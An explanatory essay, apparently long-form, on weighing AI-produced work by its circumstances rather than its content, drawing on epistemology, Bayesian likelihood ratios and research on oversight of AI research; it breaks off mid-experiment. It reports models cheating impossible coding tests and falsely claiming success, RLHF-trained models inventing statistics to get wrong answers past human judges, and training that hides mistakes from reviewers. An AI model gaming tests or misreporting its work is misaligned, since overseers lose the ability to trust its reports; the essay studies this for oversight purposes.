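# Judging AI Work by Its Circumstances Rather Than Its Content

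## Judging the work and judging how it came about

People who have to rely on a piece of work can judge it by examining it or by finding out how it came about. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, illustrates the difference with a string theory textbook written by some professors. A reader who wants to know whether the book is broadly accurate and up to date could try to understand its claims. If the physics is too hard, the reader could still look into the professors' reputation and the book's peer review. Carlsmith calls an evaluation output-focused to the extent that it looks at the book, and process-focused to the extent that it looks at whatever produced the book.

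The distinction applies to any work, but it matters more now that AI systems produce proofs, programs and research reports that the people relying on them often cannot check line by line. One widely discussed plan would go further and have AI systems do most alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The overseer is the person, team or trusted system that decides whether to accept a piece of work, and the producer is the AI system or human that did it. The overseer gets content evidence by examining the work itself, and circumstantial evidence from facts about who produced it, how and why.

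In practice the two kinds of evidence mix, because even an overseer who only reads the work relies on some view of its producer. In Carlsmith's example, a police investigator hears Bob's detailed, consistent alibi and decides that Bob is probably telling the truth, partly because of the story itself and partly because the investigator believes Bob couldn't invent a false story this good. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could invent one easily, and the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

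The dependence can also help the overseer. Carlsmith imagines a manager whose code review catches innocent mistakes but would miss a bug an employee hid on purpose. The review is still good enough if the manager has separate reasons to think this employee isn't hiding bugs.

Carlsmith thinks process-focused evaluation matters more as output-focused evaluation gets weaker, because the overseer's verdict draws on both. If reading the work yields little or nothing, any remaining confidence has to come from knowledge of the process. He uses the same idea against a natural argument for optimism, that human experts already judge each other's alignment research and could judge an AI's research in the same way. When experts read a colleague's paper, they usually have good evidence that the colleague was mostly trying to do good research. They may not have that evidence about an AI system, and without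 it they learn less from an equally careful reading.

Carlsmith treats process-focused evaluation mainly as a problem of predicting an AI system's behaviour on work that overseers can't check, given what they know about its behaviour on work they can. Some researchers look further back, to how the system was trained. In the talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Adam Kalai of OpenAI proposes evaluating the training process instead of the model, and compares that process to DNA.

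### Witnesses, mathematicians and rival experts

John Locke discussed this problem in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2* (first published in 1690). He compares two people who believe that the three angles of a triangle equal two right angles. One has followed the demonstration and sees that each step holds. The other has not, but has heard a mathematician, "a man of credit", affirm it. Locke says that the first has knowledge and the second has only probability. The second believes because of "something extraneous to the thing I believe", in this case the mathematician's habit of speaking truly.

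Locke then lists what to consider in others' testimony: the number of witnesses, their integrity, their skill, the author's design (if the testimony comes from a book), the consistency of the account and its circumstances, and any contrary testimony. Of these, a listener could judge only consistency from the account alone. Number, integrity, skill and design are all circumstantial.

Locke did not think a good witness settles everything. In his best-known example, a Dutch ambassador tells the king of Siam that water in Holland sometimes freezes so hard in winter that it would bear an elephant. The king replies that he had believed the ambassador's strange stories because he took him for a sober and fair man, but is now sure the man is lying. The king let his own sense of what is plausible outweigh favourable circumstantial evidence, and he was wrong. An overseer who meets a surprising result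 from a reliable AI system is in much the same position. Locke also warns against relying on other people's opinions, as opposed to reports from witnesses in a position to know. If the opinions of people we think well of were a good ground for belief, he says, men would have reason to be Protestants in England and Lutherans in Sweden.

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took up the harder case of a novice facing two people who both claim to be experts and who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions in the field that he trusts, and he can't become an expert before he has to decide. Assuming that people generally deserve belief doesn't help him, since that assumption supports both sides equally.

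Goldman was answering John Hardwig, a philosopher who had described a layperson's trust in an expert as necessarily blind. Goldman grants that the layperson lacks the expert's reasons for the conclusion, but argues that the layperson may have other reasons to think the expert has good ones. All circumstantial evidence supports a claim in this way, by giving us reason to think that whoever made the claim was likely to get it right.

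Goldman divides an expert's statements into esoteric and exoteric to explain why a novice can't simply listen to both arguments and pick the better one. A statement is esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice can't establish from his own knowledge whether it is true. It is exoteric if he can, either now or later. Most of the premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, and the novice is also poorly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion. A statement can move from one class to the other. Goldman's example is the claim that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, which was esoteric for ordinary people in 2000 but will become exoteric that day, when anyone in Santa Fe can check it by looking up.

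Goldman names five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

- The experts' own arguments can help even a novice who can't follow the substance, because he may notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves objections unanswered.
- Other experts may side with one of the two, though their agreement adds something only if they would have been less likely to agree had that expert been wrong.
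- People who are able to assess expertise may have rated the two, and degrees and professional accreditation are ratings of this sort.
- One expert may have an interest or a bias, which can distort a sincere opinion as well as give a reason to lie.
- The experts may have track records, meaning answers to earlier questions that the novice can now check.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best source of evidence, and Locke's second man used one when he relied on the mathematician's usual truthfulness. A novice who watches a debate also relies less on content than it seems, because he infers from the way an expert argues that she knows more and is therefore probably right. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". The philosopher Neil Levy has since objected that people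 who want to mislead the public can fake the signs that Goldman tells novices to look for.

Sometimes there is no argument to examine. Thomas Grundmann's later survey, also titled *Experts*, discusses the Indian mathematician Ramanujan, who found correct solutions to many complex problems without proofs. Grundmann holds that lay mathematicians should clearly defer to Ramanujan because he was extremely reliable. If that is right, a track record can justify belief even when the producer has no reasons to give.

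### Is it a fallacy to judge a claim by its source?

In logic, the genetic fallacy is the mistake of accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from. A valid proof is still valid even if a liar wrote it. On this view, an overseer who asks about the producer of a piece of work is no longer judging the work itself.

The objection is correct in one situation, when the person judging a claim understands the full argument for it and can check it. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a listener, Arthur, who hears a surprising claim about rocks from a famous geologist and an equally surprising one from a delinquent fourteen-year-old. Arthur reasonably gives the geologist's claim a probability of 90% and the boy's 10%. Then both speakers present equally good, full technical cases, and Arthur looks up the references and finds that they check out. If he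 understands the arguments, the geologist has at most a slight advantage left.

Yudkowsky gets the general rule from a simpler example. A sprinkler runs for ten minutes at a time, and the pavement becomes slippery one minute after it starts. Someone who knows only that the sprinkler is on should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 90%. The sprinkler is on for a tenth of the night, so someone who knows only that it is night should say 9%. Someone who knows both should still say 90%, because night affects the chance of a slippery pavement only through the sprinkler. Statisticians say that the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

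Yudkowsky thinks that arguments and experts form a similar chain. The truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and good arguments tend to produce belief in experts. An expert's belief is therefore evidence for the claim, but only because it points to arguments that the listener hasn't seen. Once the listener knows how good the arguments are, the expert's belief has nothing to add:

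P(truth | argument, expert's belief) = P(truth | argument)

Judging an argument by its content works only if the listener really knows how good the argument is. Yudkowsky says that to a listener without the technical ability, arguments are just impressive noises. He doubts that anyone can remove the need for authority completely, because a better authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and because some steps rest on intuitions that take thirty years of experience to acquire. He would give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. He adds that he has a minor erratum in one of Jaynes's books, "because algebra trumps authority".

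An overseer who can't check the work knows only how good the argument looks. A report can look good because it is good, or because its producer is skilled at making reports look good. Another of Yudkowsky's examples uses two dice. They are independent, but once a player knows that they add up to seven, learning that one shows a six reveals that the other shows a one. Similarly, once an overseer knows that a report is convincing, learning that the producer could have made a false report equally convincing should lower the overseer's confidence in it, as with Bob's alibi. An overseer who has checked every premise and step commits a fallacy by still asking who wrote them, but one who hasn't checked them, or can't, has good reason to ask.

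### Proofs that need no trust in their author

When a computer has checked a proof, knowing the proof's source adds almost nothing to a judgment of it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, a point at which smooth flow breaks down. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), some ten thousand AI agents worked on the problem and had a proof after 88 hours. An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, without a person directing each step. A second model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language for mathematics in which a program checks every inference against fixed logical rules.

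The Lean version of the proof is about 230,000 lines long, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), but nobody needs to read them all. The Next Web points out in *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* that anyone can run the check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics. Readers don't need an opinion of OpenAI's honesty or motives to judge the proof, which would be just as good if it had arrived anonymously.

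But the check establishes only that the formal statement follows from the axioms in use. A person still has to confirm that the statement is the one mathematicians had in mind, and to judge whether it is the version of the problem they care about. For the OpenAI proof, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* lists three tasks for an outsider: compile the code on a clean machine, look through its imports and axioms for anything that shouldn't be there, and compare the formal statements with alternatives C and D of the official prize problem, which OpenAI says it has established. By September 20, the essay's author had found no announcement that anyone outside the company had done all this. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports a dispute over whether the formal statement matches the informal one. It also notes that the result concerns a fluid under an outside force, and that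 mathematicians expect this version to be much easier than the one without a force and find it less interesting.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) finds a different mismatch, between the Lean code and OpenAI's written paper. The code's version of one lemma places stricter conditions on the functions involved than the paper's version does, so it covers fewer cases and is weaker. This doesn't affect the theorem that Lean checked, because its proof depends only on the code, but readers can't treat the Lean check as a check of the paper's argument.

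These tasks take real work, but much less than reading the proof, and they need not grow with it. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, which he found with Anthropic's model Claude. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, the Lean proof runs to about 17 million lines. It came with a short explanatory note. The hypothesis itself takes a sentence or two to state.

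### Work that nobody can mark right or wrong

Most work doesn't come with a checker. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is correct. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, since people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they can't define what makes it look like one. Others are hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement about the answers is also systematically flawed. Adding reviewers would help if their mistakes were random, but it helps much less when they share the same blind spot. For example, physicists in the nineteenth century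 widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905.

The difference also affects how developers can train AI systems. Much of that training uses rewards. The model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. The score can track whether the answer is correct on a crisp task, but on a hard-to-supervise task it tracks whether the judges approve.

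Bowkis and colleagues' main example of hard-to-supervise work is the overall safety assessment of a new AI system, meaning an estimate of the probability that the system is not scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Developers can't find this out by putting the system where it could do serious harm and watching what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, experiments on other models and measurements of the system's internal workings. Somebody then has to judge how strong each result is as evidence about the system's real aims, and combine the results into one number, allowing for the chance that several of them rest on the same mistaken assumption. The final number could be badly wrong even if every experiment is sound and every calculation is correct.

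In most sciences, later experiments would expose the error. Here, the developers may release the system based on the assessment, and the first sign of a mistake could be the harm the assessment was supposed to rule out.

Carlsmith makes a similar but slightly different distinction. He separates work that people can judge by a number, work they can judge by experiment and formal methods, as in normal science, and conceptual research, which they can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. He thinks people have a pretty weak record of judging conceptual research, and he counts a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough, as at least partly conceptual. But he is fairly hopeful about experimental alignment research. He thinks AI systems could do a great deal of it under human evaluation, and that the results would help people evaluate the rest.

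Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to be less hopeful. They write that tasks that look crisp are full of small judgement calls. An agent that searches another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situations to set up, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the findings. These choices affect the larger judgement about what the experiments show. Their objection seems strongest where a safety assessment relies on hundreds of such experiments and nobody has reviewed the choices. Carlsmith's hope is more plausible for a single experiment whose interpretation leads to a further testable prediction.

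Bowkis and colleagues also assume throughout that the agents doing the research are not scheming, but argue that the assessment could still mislead its readers. Carlsmith's manager needed only evidence of honesty, because the manager's review already caught innocent mistakes. Readers of a safety assessment have no such review, so they need evidence of both the producer's skill and its integrity, which Locke lists separately.

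## Why convincing work can stop being evidence of correct work

A reviewer's approval is evidence that work is right only to the extent that the reviewer is more likely to approve right work than wrong work. Suppose 70% of a producer's results are right, and a reviewer passes 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 results, the reviewer passes 665 of the 700 right ones and 60 of the 300 wrong ones. So 665 of the 725 results that pass are right, and an overseer who sees a pass can raise their confidence in that result from 70% to about 92%.

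Now suppose the wrong results look better than they used to, and the reviewer passes 90% of them. The reviewer still passes 665 right results, but also 270 wrong ones, so a pass now justifies only about 71% confidence. A pass no longer carries much information, even though the right results are the same as before and the reviewer may be reading just as carefully.

Bayes' rule gives the general form. Writing P(right | pass) for the probability that a result is right given that it passed, the rule is P(right | pass) = P(pass | right) × P(right) / P(pass). The same holds for wrong results, and dividing one equation by the other removes P(pass):

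P(right | pass) / P(wrong | pass) = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong)]

The left side is the odds that a result is right after the reviewer passes it, and the first bracket is the odds before. The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more likely a pass is if the work is right than if it is wrong. In the example, the odds start at 7 to 3, or 2.33. They rise to about 11 if the reviewer passes 20% of wrong results (a ratio of 0.95/0.20 = 4.75), but only to 2.46 if the reviewer passes 90% of them (a ratio of about 1.06). A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

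Adding more reviewers who pass 90% of wrong results doesn't help much. An overseer would need passes from 29 of them to learn as much as from one pass by a reviewer who passes only 20% of wrong results. Those 29 would also have to be independent, and reviewers with similar training tend to miss the same things. A rejection is still evidence that a result is wrong, because wrong results are twice as likely to be rejected as right ones. But the reviewer now rejects only 65 results in 1,000, so the overseer rarely gets that evidence.

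When the ratio is near 1, the verdict depends on what the overseer already knew and on whatever else they can find out. If only 10% of a producer's results were right, a pass would raise the overseer's confidence to only about 10.5%. A separate fact about the producer that is four times as likely when the work is right as when it is wrong could raise an overseer's confidence from 71% to about 91%, provided the fact doesn't depend on the same mistakes as the review.

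### How an impressive result can carry little evidence

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, apply the same formula to scientific results produced with generative AI. They point out that sound work usually looks convincing, so the top of the ratio is close to 1. The value of looking convincing as evidence therefore depends almost entirely on the bottom of the ratio, which is how often wrong work looks convincing.

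Their main example comes from neuroscience. Researchers record the brain activity of someone looking at a picture, then use AI to reconstruct the picture from the recording. The image generator has learned to make photorealistic pictures, and will do so even if the brain data contributed almost nothing. Suppose that 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic and 90% of spurious ones do. Realism then has a likelihood ratio of 1.06. Another test of the same reconstruction is whether it identifies the original picture among 100 candidates. If genuine reconstructions pass 90% of the time and spurious ones pass by luck 1% of the time, the ratio is 90.

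Kamitani and Shirakawa also explain why people overrate what they see. The generator makes only a few kinds of picture, so a good match by luck is much more likely than it seems to someone who is impressed by the detail and imagines all the pictures that could have come out. In their illustration, the observer imagines a million possibilities, the generator in effect chooses among 50, and genuine work looks convincing 90% of the time. The observer acts as if a convincing result were 900,000 times as likely to come from genuine work as from luck, but the true ratio is 45. If the researchers also try 20 analyses and report the best one, the ratio drops to about 2.7. Kamitani and Shirakawa use "phantom evidence" to mean the gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, between the evidence people think they have and the evidence they do have.

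The data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, implies that processing data after they are collected can't add information about their source. Better prose and sharper figures therefore can't make a finding more likely to be true, and a second AI system that grades only the finished report can't add information either. The inequality limits how much information a report contains, but a more skilled reviewer can still extract more of it than a less skilled one.

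The easiest remedy they propose is to put deliberately empty or wrong work through the whole review and count how much of it passes. The best remedy, where one exists, is a test that fake work can't easily pass, such as a proof checker, a prediction about data nobody has collected yet, or a physical experiment with criteria fixed in advance. A test that merely looks objective may not be enough. They describe a reanalysis of images reconstructed from brain activity. When scored on the same image features the method had optimised, the reconstructions were matched to the right original about 75% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On an independent measure, the match was close to chance.

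### What training on approval does to mistakes

Wrong work may look convincing because its producer learned from the reviewer's verdicts. Optimisation pressure is how strongly training or selection has pushed outputs towards winning a judge's approval. Before training, 700 of the 1,000 results are right, 240 are wrong in ways the reviewer notices, and 60 are wrong in ways the reviewer misses. If a developer then trains the model on the reviewer's verdicts, the training discourages the 240 noticed mistakes but rewards the 60 missed ones along with the right answers.

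The model can get approval on those 240 tasks by doing them correctly or by making mistakes that the reviewer doesn't notice. Suppose it learns to get 216 of them right. Then 916 results are right, and the reviewer passes about 930 in total, of which about 94% are right. Suppose instead that it learns to turn 210 of them into mistakes the reviewer misses. Then 700 results are right, as before, and the reviewer passes 935, of which only 71% are right. In both cases, a developer who tracks approvals sees them rise from 725 to about 930.

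Even if the model learns to do the tasks properly, a pass becomes weaker evidence. The reviewer now passes 60 of the 84 remaining wrong results (71%), because training has removed most of the mistakes it could catch. That matters little when nearly all the work is right, but an overseer can't tell from the approval rate whether the model has fixed its mistakes or hidden them. Training on approval rewards both equally, so the outcome probably depends on which is easier to learn. On a task the model can't do, hiding mistakes is the only way to raise its score.

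Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that better models will make convincing work a sign of correct work again only if training rewards truth. They compare the problem with generative adversarial networks, in which one AI model makes images and another tries to tell them apart from real ones. The image maker is trained on the judge's verdicts, and in the ideal limit the judge can do no better than guess, so its likelihood ratio is 1. This judge evaluates only whether an image is real, not whether a claim is true, but a reviewer who sees only the finished work, and whose verdicts feed back into training, is in a similar position.

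### Misleading research without a scheming researcher

Bowkis and colleagues use the idea of optimisation pressure in an argument about handing alignment research to AI systems. They imagine a series of AI agents, each of which helps people assess whether the next, more capable one is safe. They worry that the research could look sound but contain serious mistakes that nobody notices, leading the developers to release a dangerous system in good faith. They set aside scheming, and also the possibility that nobody finds a way to make the next agent safe, in which case the developers would at least know they had failed.

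The argument concerns tasks that are hard to supervise, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model shows about another. If developers train agents on human verdicts about these tasks, the agents will also learn the flaws in those verdicts. They will then make mistakes in the research, even if they don't intend to, and these will mostly be mistakes that people tend to miss, because training didn't discourage those. People will review the finished research using the same flawed judgement.

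Reviewers miss mistakes in human research too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to think that the mistakes of AI agents will be harder to find. They expect AI research to be more heavily optimised for approval than human research is. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make and no reviewer would look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model it is testing. Agents can produce more research than people can review carefully, and several papers may share one hidden mistake. Some of the agents' arguments may eventually be too strange for people to follow. And if an agent invents a flawed measure of safety, all the later research that uses the measure inherits the flaw.

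The comparison with human research seems to be the weakest step in the argument. Human scientists also write for reviewers, and their careers depend on the reviewers' approval. Whether training on approval is much worse than a career spent seeking it is an empirical question. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure the difference, but they suggest ways to do so. Researchers could give agents problems that human teams have already solved but whose solutions are too recent for the agents to have learned. Or one team could hide mistakes in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them.

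Bowkis and colleagues also cite bad behaviour by existing models. On coding tasks that testers had made impossible, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. This fits the idea that models are more likely to fake success when they can't achieve it. But these cases were easy to catch, because the testers knew that every report of success on an impossible task was false. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many current mistakes are relatively easy to catch, and their argument is mainly a prediction about harder tasks.

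### An experiment on human judges, and its flaws

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this question. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. The researchers usually trained models using an automatic substitute for those judgements, as developers also do, and then tested the models' answers on real people.

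In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The team hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests. All the judges earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

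After the model was trained, the judges approved more of its answers, but the answers were hardly more correct. The judges' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted, is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. On the reading task, it rose from 41% to 65% when the model was trained with a stand-in judge built for that task, and from 47% to 70% with a general one. On the programming task, it rose from 30% to 48%. The programming judges spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests than before, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

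Before training, the model often started out arguing for one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent, and it supported wrong answers with invented statistics that readers found persuasive. Its wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so the judges relied on simple tests, which the programs passed. One such program passed every test a judge wrote but only 27% of the full set. An earlier wrong program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

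The experiment had serious flaws, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found that the experiment's code cut off most of each story before passing it to the model. They used another AI model to check the questions, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as unanswerable from the remaining text. The automatic judge that scored the arguments during training received none of the story. The model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the judge couldn't recognise one, so the model could learn little except how to sound persuasive. Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limited information was part of the design, but the critics suspect a bug because the original paper never mentions it.

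Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three settings, the reading task with the general judge. They used a newer model, gave both model and judge the full story, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, but in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the story again and kept the newer model, it learned little, but it also didn't trade accuracy for approval as the original model had. They didn't repeat the study with human judges or rerun the programming task, where they found that cuts had left about a third of the problem descriptions incomplete.

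The experiment therefore gives little idea of how often ordinary training makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. And Wen and colleagues' human verdicts do show that a model can become much better at getting wrong answers past people trying to catch them. In the reading task, the model producing the answers usually couldn't do the work, and the judge couldn't check it. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same of some alignment research. The rerun suggests that when a model can do the task and its judge can see the relevant facts, training may mostly make the model more accurate.

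### When good writing became cheap

Wrong or weak work can also become convincing without any training against a particular reviewer, because a convincing appearance becomes easier to produce. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that a signal of quality works when it takes effort that only able people find worthwhile. If anyone can produce the signal with no effort, it no longer distinguishes able people from the rest.

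Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for this in scientific writing. They collected 2.1 million preprints, papers posted before journal review, from January 2018 to June 2024. They guessed which ones had help from a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, by comparing the words in each abstract with those in older human abstracts and in versions rewritten by a language model. They scored the complexity of the writing by the length of its sentences and words. Their rough measure of quality was whether a paper posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

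More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but with a worse chance among papers with such signs. Expert reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a large machine learning conference showed the same reversal. These results don't show that language models caused it, since the researchers who chose to use them may differ in other ways and the detection method makes mistakes. Publication within 18 months is also a crude measure of quality. The data end before the arrival of models that reason at length, so the pattern may have changed since.

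A signal that has reversed can still be informative. A reader who knew that a language model had helped with a paper could count complex prose slightly against the paper, and a reader who knew that no model had helped could count it in the paper's favour. For a reader who doesn't know, the two effects mix and may cancel out. In this case the overseer has to know how the text was produced before they can learn anything from its style.

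Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will fall back on authors' reputations and universities, which would hurt the less established researchers whom language models help most. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to describe a further danger. In the model, papers that are easy to produce overload reviewers, who then judge by appearance, so authors gain even more from writing for appearance. Both habits can persist because they benefit the authors and reviewers who have them, even if the accepted work is worth less to science. The model shows how such a cycle could work, but it isn't evidence that any field is in one.

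### What employers did when cover letters lost their value

Two studies of Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs, show how people judging a piece of writing react when it stops being informative. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application included a price and a short letter. They used a language model to score how well each letter responded to the job, and used employers' choices to estimate how much employers valued a better letter.

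Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better than average helped an applicant as much as cutting their price by about $26. In applications sent after March 2024, it was worth about $15. Over the same period, the value of a similar advantage in reputation on the site, which depends mostly on past work and ratings, rose from about $28 to $46. Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer on their letters wrote better ones, and better letters predicted that the worker would finish the job successfully. Afterwards, better letters no longer predicted success. Among letters written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer scored worse.

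Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the arrival of that tool in April 2023, using about five million letters for jobs in web programming and internet marketing. They measured how many important words a letter shared with the job description. After the tool arrived, this measure's link to getting a reply from the employer fell by 51%, and its link to getting an offer fell by 79%. Applicants used the tool for only 17% of letters, though general chatbots were also available. Employers couldn't see which letters it had been used for, so they had reason to discount all of them.

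Here employers shifted only slightly towards past reviews. The link between an applicant's rank, which depends on past reviews, and getting a reply rose by about 5%, and the link with getting an offer didn't rise at all. Employers in Galdin and Silbert's later data may have had more time to adjust, but the two studies also cover different jobs and measure letters differently. The letters also kept some value, since Cui and colleagues found that the same worker was more likely to get an offer after spending longer editing the AI's draft.

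Reputation may also be a poor replacement. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the facts employers can see about applicants, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. They used data from before ChatGPT to simulate a market in which letters carry no information. In this simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth in ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. This suggests that an overseer who loses content evidence can't assume the available circumstantial evidence will make up for it. Cui and colleagues warn that job markets without records like Freelancer.com's could suffer more.

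### What expert readers still catch

There is good evidence that whole research papers produced by AI often aren't convincing to begin with. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the resulting papers as they would submissions to a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1.

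The faults were obvious. One agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal workings to detect a change in its data, all of which failed, and concluded that no such signal could help. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The other paper studied personality traits that the agent seemed to have picked by hand, and its reviewer found the choice of experiments bizarre. Both reviewers complained about unclear writing. The agents handled the programming and the experiments well, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

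An AI reviewer that read only the finished drafts never recommended acceptance over many rounds of revision, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. But both papers deserved rejection, so the reviewer may have been recognising bad work or may simply reject everything, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. Nobody can work out its likelihood ratio without also testing it on good papers. A different AI reviewing tool recommended acceptance for early drafts, and the agents gave that verdict too much weight.

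The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. They had also spent months on these questions, which few overseers will have done. Two papers are a very small sample, and the team plans to repeat the test with newer models. Even so, the result counts against any claim that AI research in general already looks right to experts when it is wrong. The premise is still mostly a prediction for careful expert review of AI research, though it has much better support for quick judgements based on style, such as those of an employer skimming letters.

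The prediction is more plausible when whoever produces the work is trying to get it past a judge. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents wrote up fabricated research without running any experiments, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of the papers. They also cite an audit of AI research systems, which found faults that can leave little trace in the final paper, such as choosing the most flattering result afterwards. Auditors detected such faults with 53.7% accuracy from the manuscripts alone, and with 81.5% accuracy when they could also see records of how the systems had done the work.

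## Where the work came from: models, data and records of origin

Records of how work was done help an overseer only if the overseer knows which work they belong to and whether anyone has changed them since. The provenance of a piece of work is its recorded origin. For work by an AI system, a useful provenance record contains at least six things:

- The exact version of the model, and the base model its developer started from. A product name can cover several versions, so the record should identify the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves.
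- The training data, including which parts of it other AI models wrote.
- The instructions, meaning the user's request and the system prompt, a standing text that the developer places before the conversation.
- The tools the model could use, such as a web browser or a program that runs code.
- The inputs the model read while working, and where each one came from.
- Every later edit, and who or what made it.

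An overseer who discovers that a model version makes a certain kind of mistake, or that a dataset is faulty, can use the record to find the work that relied on it without rereading everything. Users of commercial models usually can't complete this record because developers rarely publish their training data.

### How hashes and signatures protect a record

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, a changed comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. An overseer who noted a report's hash in March can compute it again in June, and if the two match, the report hasn't changed.

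A log with many entries needs more protection, because someone could delete an entry or reorder several. Hash-linking makes this detectable by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of each new one. If H is the hash function and eₙ is the nth entry, the nth hash is:

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Suppose a log has 100 hash-linked entries and someone alters the 40th. That changes its hash and every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log can recompute all 61 hashes in a fraction of a second, so hash-linking alone doesn't stop them from hiding the change. But if somebody else kept a copy of the original 100th hash, the rewritten log won't match it.

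A digital signature connects a record to whoever signed it. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The procedure has three steps:

1. The signer computes the record's hash and uses the private key to produce a signature from it.
2. The signer sends out the record together with the signature.
3. A reader hashes the record that arrived and uses the public key to check that the signature fits this hash.

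The check fails if anyone has changed the record or if a different private key produced the signature.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed exactly this record, but not that the record is true. A developer can sign a false statement that no person edited a report, and the signature will still be valid. A signed record therefore deserves at most as much trust as the signer did at the time of signing. It will also omit any event that nobody wrote down. Because a signer can later write and sign a different history, it's important to keep copies outside the signer's control, especially if the AI system can alter its own records.

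### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The origin of training data can matter even if every item looks harmless. Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a student can acquire its teacher's preferences from data that seem unrelated to those preferences. They called this subliminal learning.

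*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell the teacher model in a system prompt that it loves a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but properly formatted numbers, which leaves 10,000 examples. They then train the student, a fresh copy of the same original model, on these examples without the system prompt. Finally, they ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

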